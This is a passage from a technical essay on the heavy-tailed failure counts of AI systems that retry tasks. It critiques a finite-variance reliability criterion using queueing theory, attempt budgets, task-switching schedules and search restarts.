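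The tail exponent depends on the choice of problems as well as on the system. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and partly because researchers prefer to report striking patterns. The same system could therefore have a quite different exponent on a company's own tasks.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, add that some datasets may not follow a power law, and that a power law usually holds only at large k. Their example is the failure curve A/k^α + B/k^β, where A is much larger than B and α is larger than β. The first term dominates at small k, and the second dominates at large k because it falls more slowly.

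This makes the criterion sensitive to small groups of tasks. Suppose 99% of tasks come from the Beta(2.5, 2.5) population and 1% from Beta(0.5, 0.5). The chance of ten or more failures rises only from 2.8% to 3.0%, but the chance of 1,000 or more becomes about 300 times as large, and the mean becomes infinite.

### Impossible tasks and finite sets of tasks

If any share of tasks has p exactly zero, both the mean and the variance are infinite. The criterion therefore gives the same result whether one task in a million is impossible or one in two.

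A task can be impossible because the system lacks a tool or information, or because the marking is wrong. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could not reach 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because one reference answer was incorrect. If the marking is taken literally, that one error makes the model's mean failure count on the test infinite. Levi allows for unsolvable tasks by multiplying the pass@k formula by a ceiling, the highest value pass@k can reach.

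Failures alone cannot prove that p is zero. Every Pythia model failed on every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. But as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would eventually solve every problem.

For a finite set of tasks, each with p above zero, all the moments are finite. Once k is large enough, only the hardest task contributes much to the average, and its chance of continued failure falls exponentially. A benchmark of 128 solvable problems can follow a power law over a long range of k, but the decay eventually becomes exponential, so every system that can solve all 128 meets the criterion on that benchmark.

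The same happens in an infinite population if p has a lower limit above zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues show for evenly spread values of p. If p is spread evenly between one in a million and 1, the mean failure count is about 13 and the variance about 2 million. Lowering the limit to zero makes both infinite, although it changes only one task in a million, which a user would be very unlikely to notice.

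### When one attempt affects the next

So far we have assumed that each attempt is an independent draw with the same p. Kazdan and colleagues note that this assumption excludes methods such as self-reflection and code repair, in which a model uses its failed attempts to guide the next one.

Learning from failures can thin the tail. Suppose the chance of success on a task is p on the first attempt, 2p on the second, 3p on the third, and so on. For a hard task, the chance of k failures in a row is then about e^(−pk²/2) instead of e^(−pk), and the same averaging as before gives a tail that falls like k^(−2a) instead of k^(−a). A population with a = 1.5, which had an infinite variance without learning, now has a tail exponent of 3 and meets the criterion.

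Repeating the same mistake makes the tail heavier instead. If the chance of success shrinks over successive attempts from p to p/√2, then p/√3 and so on, the chance of k failures is about e^(−2p√k), and the tail exponent falls from a to a/2. For the Beta(2.5, 2.5) population, the exponent would fall to 1.25, and the variance of the failure count would become infinite.

The chance of success has to keep rising with further failures to change the tail's exponent. If the first failure doubles the chance of success on a hard task and later failures add nothing, the tail shrinks by a factor of 2^a. That reduction may be useful, but the exponent stays at a.

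Dependence between attempts can create a heavy tail even when all tasks are equally hard. Levi offers a second model in which every task has the same p but later attempts count for less because they resemble earlier ones. In one version, the second attempt counts as half a fresh attempt, the third as a third, and so on. After k attempts, the system has made the equivalent of only about ln k independent ones, so the chance of k failures falls roughly like (1−p)^(ln k), which is a power law in k. With p = 0.5, the tail exponent is about 0.69 and the mean is infinite. If the contribution of each new attempt shrinks faster than this, the total stays below a fixed limit, and the system never solves some tasks.

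Levi's two models fit the pass@k curves about equally well at large k, so a curve averaged over tasks cannot show whether hard tasks or repetitive attempts cause the heavy tail. In Brown and colleagues' data, the cause is clearly hard tasks, because all the attempts were independent and failures on individual problems fell exponentially. For an agent that remembers its failures, the cause could be hard tasks, repetitive attempts, or both.

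Experiments by Meir and colleagues suggest that showing a model its previous wrong answer can help or hurt, depending on the model. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two Llama models in rounds, retrying only the unsolved ones. Each retry either started afresh or included the previous answer and a note that it was wrong. With at most two attempts per problem, showing the wrong answer raised the share that the 8-billion-parameter model left unsolved from 1.8% to 5.8%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.5%. Two attempts are too few to estimate a tail exponent, and a coding agent that can see which test failed, and why, gets much more information than a note that its answer is wrong.

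## What does a finite variance guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The best argument for the finite-variance criterion concerns running many tasks. Someone who pays for every attempt wants to know what a batch of tasks will cost, and someone who sends tasks to a busy system wants to know how long the wait will be. A finite variance matters for both the cost and the wait, as long as the system retries each task until it succeeds.

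### The cost of a batch

Suppose a batch contains n tasks, drawn independently from the same task population, and let μ be the mean failure count. If μ is finite, the average failure count over the batch approaches μ as n grows (the law of large numbers). How fast it does so depends on the variance, σ². If σ² is finite, the central limit theorem gives

total failures ≈ nμ + σ√n · Z,

where Z follows the standard normal curve. Dividing by n, the average misses μ by an amount of order 1/√n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many tasks.

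Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, gives the version of the theorem for an infinite variance, with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2:

total failures ≈ nμ + n^(1/α) · Y,

where Y follows a stable law, here a lopsided distribution with the same tail exponent α. The average now misses μ by an amount of order 1/n^(1−1/α). At α = 1.5 this is one over the cube root of n, and halving the error takes eight times as many tasks. At α = 1.25 it takes 32 times as many.

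Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calculates how many observations from a one-sided stable law are needed to make the average as steady as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The number is 44 at an exponent of 1.875, 79 at 1.75, 737 at 1.5, and about 1.9 million at 1.25. An infinite variance is therefore a minor problem for budgeting when the exponent is just below 2 and a serious one when it is well below 2, but the criterion treats both cases the same way.

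This example compares two of the earlier beta populations. Beta(2.5, 2.5) has a mean of 1.67 failures and a variance of 22.2, while Beta(1.5, 1.5) has a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. Each task also needs one successful attempt, so the averages are 2.67 and 4 attempts per task. The table shows how many attempts a customer should expect to pay for, and how many more to set aside for a 99% chance of finishing the batch.

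| Batch | Population | Expected attempts | Extra for 99% safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks | Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 26,667 | about 1,100 (4%) |
| 10,000 tasks | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 40,000 | about 17,200 (43%) |
| 1 million tasks | Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 2.67 million | about 11,000 (0.4%) |
| 1 million tasks | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 4 million | about 371,000 (9%) |

The Beta(2.5, 2.5) margins come from the normal curve. The standard deviation of the total for 10,000 tasks is √(10,000 × 22.2), or 471, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The Beta(1.5, 1.5) margins instead use the fact that a large overrun usually comes from a single task. The chance of an overrun of at least k is then roughly the chance that one of the n tasks fails at least k times, or n·P(X ≥ k). For this population, P(X ≥ k) is about 2.26/k^1.5, so with 10,000 tasks the chance falls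 to 1% when k is about 17,200.

Wierman calls this the "catastrophe principle". If 50 students have a million Instagram followers between them, one of them is probably a celebrity, whereas if their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably a little tall. In *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum*, Godrèche (2018) plots six sets of 500 draws from a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 3, each chosen because it adds up to 6,000 instead of the expected 1,500. In five sets, one draw accounts for roughly the whole excess of 4,500, and in the sixth, two large draws do. The other draws look ordinary. A customer with such an overrun would find that one task caused the overrun and thousands of others went as planned.

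This supports Zhan and colleagues' worry that a system at the Capable Level can get stuck without warning. But a finite variance doesn't remove the problem, because the catastrophe principle, by which rare, large overruns come from single tasks, holds for every power-law tail, including those with exponents above 2. In the Beta(2.5, 2.5) batch of 10,000 tasks, the chance of a 10% overrun is about 1 in 130 million under the normal curve, but the chance that a single task causes one is about 1 in 2,000. The central limit theorem describes the ordinary fluctuations of the total, which a finite variance makes manageable, rather than these rare overruns. Godrèche notes that the catastrophe principle also holds for some tails thinner than any power law, such as the stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

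A finite variance also means that standard error bars and significance tests work on large enough samples. Tang and Han (2021), in *Hypothesis Test of a Truncated Sample Mean for the Extremely Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, point out that most stable laws have no explicit formula for their density, which makes them awkward to use in tests. They restore the normal curve by discarding values above a limit that grows slowly with the sample size, but the test then concerns the mean of the remaining values.

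### Waiting in a queue

The queueing argument is stronger, because there an infinite variance makes the average itself infinite.

Suppose tasks arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the system works on them one at a time in order of arrival. Measure time in attempts, and let S = X + 1 be the number of attempts a task takes. The load, ρ = λE[S], is the fraction of time the system is busy, and it has to be below 1 or the queue grows forever.

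A newly arrived task waits for two things. The first is the rest of the task now in progress, whose average we can call R (counting zero when the system is idle). The second is the tasks already in the queue. If W is the mean wait, there are λW tasks in the queue on average, and each takes E[S] attempts. So

W = R + λW·E[S] = R + ρW, which gives W = R/(1−ρ).

To find R, plot the attempts remaining on the current task against time. A task that takes S attempts starts at height S and falls to zero over a time S, which makes a triangle of area S²/2. Since λ tasks pass through per unit of time, the average height of the plot is λE[S²]/2. Random arrivals see the system in its average state, so this is also R, and

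W = λE[S²] / (2(1−ρ)).

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. The square matters because a new arrival is more likely to land in the middle of a long task, since long tasks take up more time. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) describes a queue in which most customers need almost no time, but the few who need long service occupy the server for most of the day. In the Beta(2.5, 2.5) population, the average task takes 2.67 attempts, but an arrival that finds the system busy waits an average of 5.5 more attempts just for the current task to finish.

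Here are the mean waits at 80% load:

| Population | Mean attempts per task | Mean wait, in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task takes exactly 2.67 attempts | 2.67 | 5.3 |
| Equally hard tasks (geometric count) | 2.67 | 8.7 |
| Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 2.67 | 22 |
| Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 4 | infinite |

E[S²] is finite exactly when the variance of X is finite, so for a single worker the criterion correctly separates cases where the mean wait can be finite from cases where it can't. Lowering the load doesn't help when the variance is infinite. For Beta(1.5, 1.5), the formula gives an infinite mean wait at any load above zero.

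An infinite mean wait doesn't mean that any task waits forever. Foss and Korshunov (2011), in *On Large Delays in Multi-Server Queues with Heavy Tails*, explain that waiting times settle into a stable pattern whenever the load is below capacity. They also give the standard result for long waits with a single worker:

P(wait > x) ≈ ρ/(1−ρ) · (1/E[S]) · ∫ P(S > y) dy, with the integral running from x to infinity.

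The integral lowers the tail exponent by 1, so waits have a heavier tail than the tasks that cause them. For Beta(1.5, 1.5) at 80% load, about one task in 22 waits for more than 10,000 attempts. For Beta(2.5, 2.5), about one in 55,000 does. The first system seems unsuitable for a help desk, but you could not tell that from its mean failure count of 3.

But the argument assumes a single worker who never puts a task aside. With several workers, a stuck task blocks only one of them. Foss and Korshunov's results imply that, at a tail exponent of 1.5, the mean wait is finite if at least three workers remain after subtracting the average number kept busy by the load, rounded down. Eleven copies of a system at 80% load have an average of 8.8 busy, so subtracting eight leaves three, and the mean wait is finite. Enough spare workers make the mean wait finite for any exponent above 1, and copying a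 software agent is usually easier than hiring another person.

The infinite wait is partly a result of handling tasks in the order they arrive. Wierman notes that first come, first served is a good rule for light tails and a bad one for heavy tails, because one large job can hold up many small ones. For heavy tails, Wierman recommends working on whichever job has the least left to do, but nobody can know that in advance when the job is trial and error. The system could instead take turns, giving each open task one attempt before returning to the first. In the idealised version, where the system always divides its time equally among the open tasks, the mean time from arrival to completion is E[S]/(1−ρ), whatever the variance, which is 20 attempts for Beta(1.5, 1.5) at 80% load.

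Among systems with finite variances, how long people wait depends on the size of E[S²]. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the formula to human work assisted by AI. In the paper's example, a person needs an hour on average to do a task by hand. With AI, the person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the review and returns as extra work. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while the variance rises from 0.1 to 0.9 (in hours squared). If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. When more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because the time saved on the average task then matters more than the added variance. Both variances are finite, so the criterion could not help a manager choose between the two ways of working.

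### The chance that one task goes badly

So far the benefits of a finite variance have been about averages. For a single task, a user wants to know the chance of a very long run of failures, and the mean and variance do put a limit on it. For any u of zero or more, a count at least t above the mean makes (X − μ + u)² at least (t + u)². The average of (X − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the chance of such a count is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². This is smallest when u = σ²/t, which gives the one-sided Chebyshev inequality:

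P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

The bound is safe but usually very loose:

| Failure count | Event | Chebyshev bound | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 100 or more failures | 1 in 440 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 1,000 or more failures | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 10 or more failures | 1 in 42 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 100 or more failures | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 10^30 |

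No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter than this inequality. If a system solves 99% of tasks at the first attempt and fails exactly 100 times on each of the others, its failure count has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99. For 100 or more failures, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1%, which is the actual probability.

The same inequality gives a safety margin for a batch. For the 10,000 Beta(2.5, 2.5) tasks, a customer who knew only the mean and variance would need about 4,700 extra attempts to be 99% sure of finishing the batch, more than four times the 1,100 calculated from a normal curve.

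All of these bounds need the value of the variance, but the criterion requires only that the variance be finite, which is a much weaker condition. If the variance is finite, k²·P(X ≥ k) approaches zero as k grows, so the chance of at least k failures eventually falls faster than 1/k². That decline could begin after ten failures or after ten billion. A user who knows only that a system meets the criterion can't set any upper bound below 100% on the chance that the next task will take more than a thousand attempts.

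### A good system that fails and a hopeless one that passes

It is easy to construct a pair of systems that shows how much this matters. For System A, let the chance of more than k failures be

P(X > k) = 0.001 · (1+k)^(−1.5).

System A solves 99.9% of tasks at the first attempt and averages 0.0026 failures per task, but its failure count has a tail exponent of 1.5, so the variance is infinite. System B, the earlier example, succeeds about once in a million attempts on every task. Its failure count is geometric with a mean of one million, so the variance is finite.

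The next table gives the chance that a task is still unsolved when the attempt budget runs out.

| Attempt budget | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32 million | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 37% |
| 10 million | 1 in 32 trillion | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^43 |

System A is more likely than System B to have solved a task within any given number of attempts up to about 33 million, which is just over a year of work at one attempt per second. Beyond that point B is more likely to have solved it, but by then each system has left about one task in 190 trillion unsolved. Yet only B meets the criterion, so in the terms Zhan and colleagues use, B is at the Autonomous Level and A needs supervision.

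The purpose of requiring a finite variance was predictability, but B has a smaller relative safety margin than A only on batches of more than about 1.6 million tasks. For a batch of a million tasks, A needs about 2,200 attempts beyond its expected number for 99% safety, a margin of 0.2%. B's margin is also about 0.2%, but its expected number of attempts is a trillion.

The mean wait given by the queueing formula is mathematically correct but useless for choosing between A and B. Suppose a task arrives every 1.25 million attempts on average, which keeps B busy 80% of the time. B's mean wait is then about 4 million attempts. At the same arrival rate, A is almost always idle, and fewer than one task in a million has to wait. But A's mean wait is infinite because E[S²] is infinite.

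Whether the variance is finite depends only on the far tail of the distribution. Changing the probabilities of failure counts below a million can't make a finite variance infinite or an infinite one finite, yet a user's experience depends almost entirely on those counts. The criterion therefore doesn't account for scale, which matters because a reliable system is one that rarely fails more often than its user can tolerate.

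### "Smaller is better"

Zhan and colleagues could reply that their definition of the Survival Game also links smaller expectations and variances of the failure count to higher intelligence. On this reading, finiteness gives only a coarse first sorting into the three levels, and the sizes of the mean and variance then separate a good autonomous system from a terrible one. System B would therefore be autonomous but very unintelligent.

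I think this reply is fair, but it doesn't fix the criterion. A has a far smaller mean than B and a larger variance, so the definition ranks A higher on one measure and B higher on the other, and it gives no rule for trading them off. Zhan and colleagues also write that a lower probability of a large failure count suggests higher intelligence, but the ranking then depends on what "large" means. A does much better if it means a thousand, and B does better if it means a hundred million. The practical conclusion, whether the system may work without supervision, depends only on the levels, which don't account for size.

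A better defence is that systems like B don't occur among the distributions Zhan and colleagues have in mind. If failure counts follow one power law from the first failure, the exponent determines both the scale and the tail. In the earlier family where P(X ≥ k) = 1/(k+1)^α, every system with a finite variance solves more than 75% of tasks at the first attempt and averages fewer than 0.65 failures. Within that family, then, a finite variance does imply good performance.

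But this holds only if the power law applies from the lowest counts, and on the writing tests their own plotted points curve away from the straight line at counts below 10. Most distributions have a separate scale parameter. In a beta population, changing b doesn't change the tail exponent, so Beta(2.5, 1500) has the same one as Beta(2.5, 2.5). It meets the criterion despite a first-attempt success rate of 0.17% and an average of 1,000 failures per task. To exclude it, someone has to set a limit on the number of failures.

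## Does infinite variance matter when every attempt budget is finite?

In practice, a system has a finite attempt budget K. After K failures, it stops and abandons the task or hands it to someone else. The recorded failure count is therefore the smaller of X and K. Because this count cannot exceed K, all its moments are finite, and every system meets the finite-variance criterion. If this objection is right, the criterion depends on attempts beyond the budget, which no system will make.

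The objection is correct for any single budget, but the capped mean and variance change with the budget, and the tail exponent determines how quickly.

### How the moments grow with the cap

The earlier sums for the means of X and X² now stop at the cap, k = K. If P(X ≥ k) is about c·k^(−α), each term of the second sum, (2k − 1)·P(X ≥ k), is about 2c·k^(1−α). At α = 1.5, the terms are about 2c/√k and add up to about 4c√K. Raising the cap 100-fold therefore multiplies the mean of X² by about 10. If α is above 2, the sum approaches a finite limit as K grows.

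The table applies this to the three beta populations, all of which have an average success probability of 50%.

| Attempt budget | Beta(0.5, 0.5), mean | Beta(1.5, 1.5), mean | Beta(1.5, 1.5), variance | Beta(2.5, 2.5), variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.3 | 2.55 | 60 | 15.3 |
| 10,000 | 112 | 2.95 | 867 | 21.5 |
| 1 million | 1,127 | 3.00 | 8,991 | 22.2 |
| No limit | infinite | 3 | infinite | 22.2 |

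For Beta(2.5, 2.5), the variance hardly changes once the budget exceeds 10,000, so it describes the system and its tasks. For Beta(1.5, 1.5), the variance depends on the budget and means little unless the budget is also given. Infinite variance is shorthand for this dependence, which exists even though every real budget is finite.

The budget can matter a great deal even when the variance is finite. For System B, which succeeds once in a million attempts, raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 raises the mean capped count from about 100 to about 9,950. A user learns more from comparing the mean capped count at two feasible budgets than from knowing the limit.

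When the exponent α is below 1, a capped system also wastes many attempts on tasks it abandons. With a budget of 100, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) population takes 11.3 attempts per task on average, and 5.6 of those go to the one task in 18 that the system abandons. Raising the budget doesn't help, because the wasted share approaches 1 − α as the budget grows. Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.12 for a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, which would make the wasted share 88% for large budgets.

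### Soft and hard truncation

Whether a cap makes the total number of attempts in a batch predictable also depends on the number of tasks. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, studied sums of n capped draws from a distribution with a tail exponent below 2, letting the cap K rise with n. The result depends on n·P(X > K), the expected number of draws that would exceed the cap without truncation. They call the truncation soft if this number approaches zero and hard if it grows without limit.

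Under soft truncation, the sum has the same skewed stable limit as it would without a cap. The capped and uncapped sums differ only if at least one draw exceeds the cap, and the probability of that is at most n·P(X > K), which approaches zero. Under hard truncation, many draws reach the cap and no single draw can dominate the sum, so the limit is normal. If the expected number of draws above the cap, n·P(X > K), instead approaches a positive finite value, the limit is a stable law with its largest jumps cut off.

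With Beta(1.5, 1.5) and a budget of 1,000 attempts, about one task in 14,000 exhausts the budget. A customer with 100 tasks expects 0.007 of them to reach the cap, so the cap is practically irrelevant to that customer. A customer with a million tasks expects about 71 to reach it and can use the normal curve. Both customers have the same system and budget, so neither can choose the right statistics from the tail exponent alone.

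A customer can also choose a budget low enough to cut off much of the tail of the failure distribution. For 10,000 tasks from this population, the earlier calculation required about 17,200 extra attempts for 99% safety. With a budget of 100 attempts per task, about 1,800 extra attempts are enough, and about 22 tasks remain unsolved. Giving up on 0.2% of the tasks therefore provides most of the predictability expected from a finite variance, but whether that is acceptable depends on what those tasks were.

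Whoever sets an attempt budget knows the cap, but an unknown limit is much harder to find from data. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky tested 22 million records of the sizes of objects sent over a computer network and could reject neither soft nor hard truncation.

### Shadow moments

Some limits are natural but very remote. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, but records of war deaths have such a heavy tail that a fitted exponent could imply an infinite mean. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) show how to calculate the mean in such cases. They call it the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

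Suppose a quantity Y lies between L and a huge upper limit H. They transform it into

Z = L − H·log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Far below H, Z is almost equal to Y, so the two look the same in any realistic sample. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity, so Z has no upper limit and analysts can fit a standard heavy-tailed distribution to its largest values. They then convert the fitted distribution back to the scale of Y and calculate the mean of Y, which is finite even if the mean of Z is infinite.

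If the exponent α is below 1, the shadow mean grows roughly like H^(1−α). For example, suppose the chance of more than x failures appears to be 1/√(1+x), and no task can take more than a million attempts. The shadow mean is then about 1,770 failures, and raising the limit to 100 million attempts increases it to about 17,700. Zhan and colleagues treat a remote limit as infinite under their Infinity Assumption. Taleb and Cirillo instead include the limit in the calculation, and the shadow mean depends heavily on it.

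The method suits natural limits better than attempt budgets. With a budget of K attempts, every abandoned task has exactly K failures, so the distribution has a spike at K that the smooth transformation doesn't reproduce. For a budget, summing P(X ≥ k) from k = 1 to K already gives the exact mean.

### Moving on after every failure

In the cases so far, the system works on each task until it succeeds or exhausts the budget. Meir and colleagues call the version without a budget solve-to-completion and compare it with their Reset-and-Discard method. Under Reset-and-Discard, the system moves on after every attempt, discards the tasks it has solved, and returns to a failed task only after trying all the others. This kind of turn-taking also shortens waits in a queue.

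Their analysis of solve-to-completion uses renewal theory, the study of processes that start afresh after each event. Let m(t) be the expected number of tasks solved in t attempts, and f(j) the chance that a task takes exactly j attempts. If the first task takes j attempts, the system has solved one task and starts again with t − j attempts left. So

m(t) = F(t) + f(1)·m(t−1) + f(2)·m(t−2) + … + f(t)·m(0),

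where F(t), the chance of solving the first task within t attempts, is pass@t.

If the mean number of attempts per task is finite, the number of tasks solved in t total attempts, m(t), eventually grows in proportion to t. If the tail exponent α is below 1, m(t) grows only like t^α, because the hardest of n tasks takes on the order of n^(1/α) attempts, which is a large part of the total for all n.

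For Beta(0.5, 0.5), solve-to-completion solves about 112 tasks in 10,000 attempts and only about 1,127 in a million. The number solved is also very unpredictable, because its standard deviation stays at about 76% of its mean however long the system runs, according to Meir and colleagues' formula.

Now suppose the system makes at most τ attempts at a task before going on to a new one, and the supply of new tasks never runs out. The mean cost of a solved task is the average number of attempts per visit divided by the share of visits that succeed. For Beta(0.5, 0.5) this gives:

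| Attempts per visit, at most | Mean attempts per solved task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 11.9 |
| No limit | infinite |

Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per visit is best for every distribution of difficulty. A task with success probability p survives n failures with probability (1−p)^n. Averaging over tasks, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is

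E[p(1−p)^n] / E[(1−p)^n].

If p is a task's chance of success on each attempt, the chance of success after n failures is E[p(1−p)^n] / E[(1−p)^n]. The numerator equals E[p]·E[(1−p)^n] plus the covariance of p and (1−p)^n. When tasks differ in difficulty, that covariance is negative because (1−p)^n falls as p rises. The chance of success after n failures is therefore below E[p], the chance on a new task. By the same argument, each further failure lowers the chance again for the tasks still unsolved. If nothing else distinguishes the tasks, the next attempt should go to the one with the fewest failures.

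With a steady supply of new tasks, the mean number of attempts per solved task is 1/E[p], which is 2 for all three beta populations. Under solve-to-completion, the mean is 2.67 attempts per task for Beta(2.5, 2.5), 4 for Beta(1.5, 1.5) and infinite for Beta(0.5, 0.5). The number of failures between one solved task and the next is geometric, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Changing only the order of the work thus makes three systems that Zhan and colleagues would put at different levels equally productive and equally predictable.

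This is a serious problem for treating the mean and variance as a measure of intelligence. Each task's failure count is unchanged, but the burden and predictability a user experiences depend on the schedule as well as the system.

### The experiments

Meir and colleagues compared the two methods by recording the results of repeated attempts at each problem and then replaying both methods many times on shuffled copies of those results. The table gives the share of problems solved when the total number of attempts equaled the number of problems, and when it reached five times that number.

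| Problems and model | Attempts per problem, on average | Solve-to-completion | Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval), Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.3% | 63.7% |
| Short programs (HumanEval), Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 39.8% | 88.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 9.7% | 71.8% |
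| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 46.5% | 90.3% |

They also replayed Brown and colleagues' runs of the coding agent on 266 SWE-bench Lite issues. Reset-and-Discard solved 5% of the issues in 95 attempts, compared with 3,340 for solve-to-completion. Solving 25% took 922 attempts instead of 16,165.

These savings are large partly because solve-to-completion is a poor way to work. Few people would run an agent 250 times on one bug while hundreds of others waited. An ordinary cap on attempts before moving on recovers much of the gain. On HumanEval, with the small Llama model and an average of five attempts per problem, moving on after four failures solved 83.6% of the problems, compared with 88.2% for moving on after every failure. Moving on after eight solved only 52.2%. The savings were also smaller for a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At its default reasoning effort,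 attempts on HumanEval fell by a factor of about 2.4.

### What Reset-and-Discard leaves undone

In the Beta(0.5, 0.5) population, half of all tasks fail at the first attempt. With an endless supply of new tasks, the system never needs to return to the failed ones, so it can average two attempts per solved task while leaving half of the tasks it tries unsolved.

With a fixed pool it does return, and progress slows. The system solves 500 of 1,000 such tasks in the first round. After ten rounds it has solved about 824 in about 3,500 attempts, and after 100 rounds about 944 in about 11,300. The remaining 56 have an average success probability of about 0.5%, so the next success will take around 200 attempts.

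Reset-and-Discard doesn't reduce the total number of attempts for someone who needs every task done. If attempts are independent, each task still takes X + 1 attempts, whatever order the system makes them in. The GSM8K rows show this on a small scale, with both methods reaching 99.0% after five attempts per problem. Reset-and-Discard produces solved tasks sooner, which is useful to a service with more work than it can finish, but much less useful to a hospital that has to process every record.

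Hard tasks do even worse when the system has information about them. Bae (2026) agrees in *Give Up to Get More* that taking turns is optimal when nothing distinguishes the unsolved tasks. But with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem, using a record of which problems a related model had solved raised the share of MATH problems that a small Pythia model solved from 14% to 27%. The gain came from concentrating attempts on problems that looked solvable. Bae also shows that when attempts must be assigned in advance, the best plan gives none to problems that are hopeless at the current budget.

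These methods also need a verifier, something that recognises a correct answer. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every failure remains best with an imperfect verifier, as long as its false acceptance and false rejection rates sum to less than 1. But the verifier's mistakes still limit how many problems are solved. On MMLU-Pro with the small Llama model, when the simulated verifier accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, both methods stopped at 63.1% of problems correctly solved. With a perfect verifier, Reset-and-Discard reached 87.0%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, as attempts increase, the success rate levels off at the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right.

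False acceptances can make an unreliable system meet the criterion. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and nearly all right ones. Every attempt then has at least a 5% chance of ending the search, even on an impossible task, so the recorded failure count has a mean of at most 19 and a variance of at most 380. Even a system that is never right would meet the criterion. Replacing the verifier with a better one could make the variance infinite again. A finite variance therefore means little until someone has measured how often the verifier accepts wrong answers.

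### Restarting a search

Computer scientists found heavy tails in trial-and-error search long before language models. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues studied backtracking search, which builds a solution one choice at a time and undoes earlier choices when it reaches a dead end. One problem was to complete a partly filled square grid so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. They ran a randomised search 10,000 times on the same grid. Half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks.

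For the problems they tabulated, the tail exponents ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. They also noted that these heavy tails are, strictly speaking, truncated because a search tree is finite, but that the limit grows exponentially with problem size and searches generally don't reach it in practice.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that the long runs come from bad early choices. Some variables largely determine the rest, and a search that sets other variables first can spend a very long time in a part of the tree that contains no solution.

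Their remedy was to stop a run after a fixed number of backtracks, c, and restart with new random choices. If a single run without this cutoff takes B backtracks, the chance that the restarted search needs more than s backtracks in total is at most P(B > c)^⌊s/c⌋. As long as a run has some chance of finishing within c backtracks, this probability falls exponentially as s grows, and all moments of the total are finite.

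On a larger grid with 300 backtracks in total, restarting after every 4 backtracks cut the failure rate from about 70% to about 0.01%. On a planning problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, the program with randomness and restarts found a solution in 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original program, which had neither.

The mean number of backtracks depends heavily on the cutoff. On the planning problem, it was 1,861 with a cutoff of 16, but about 148,000 with a cutoff of 4 and 308,000 with a cutoff of 128,000. Stopping too early is wasteful because a run needs a few steps to make progress. In Reset-and-Discard, by contrast, each attempt is already a complete run, and a failed attempt does not bring the next one closer to success.

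Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in *Optimal speedup of Las Vegas algorithms* (1993) that restarting at one fixed cutoff is optimal if the distribution of run lengths is known. For an unknown distribution, they gave a universal schedule whose run lengths are powers of two, in which every second run of a given length is followed by one twice as long (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on). Gomes and colleagues found that this schedule often took too long to become effective in practice.

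Restarting a search and switching tasks can both end a long run of failures, but only restarting helps solve the original problem. In the search experiments, the heavy tail comes from variation within a single problem, caused by unlucky early choices. A restart removes the tail by replacing those choices, and the search then solves the same problem. In a population of easy and hard tasks with independent attempts, the heavy tail comes from variation between tasks. Every attempt already starts afresh, so a restart leaves p unchanged, and only a different task offers a better chance. Switching therefore avoids the heavy tail but leaves the hard task unsolved.

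Both kinds can occur together. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) looked for a single restart schedule to use on every problem in a set, where the distribution of run lengths may differ between problems.

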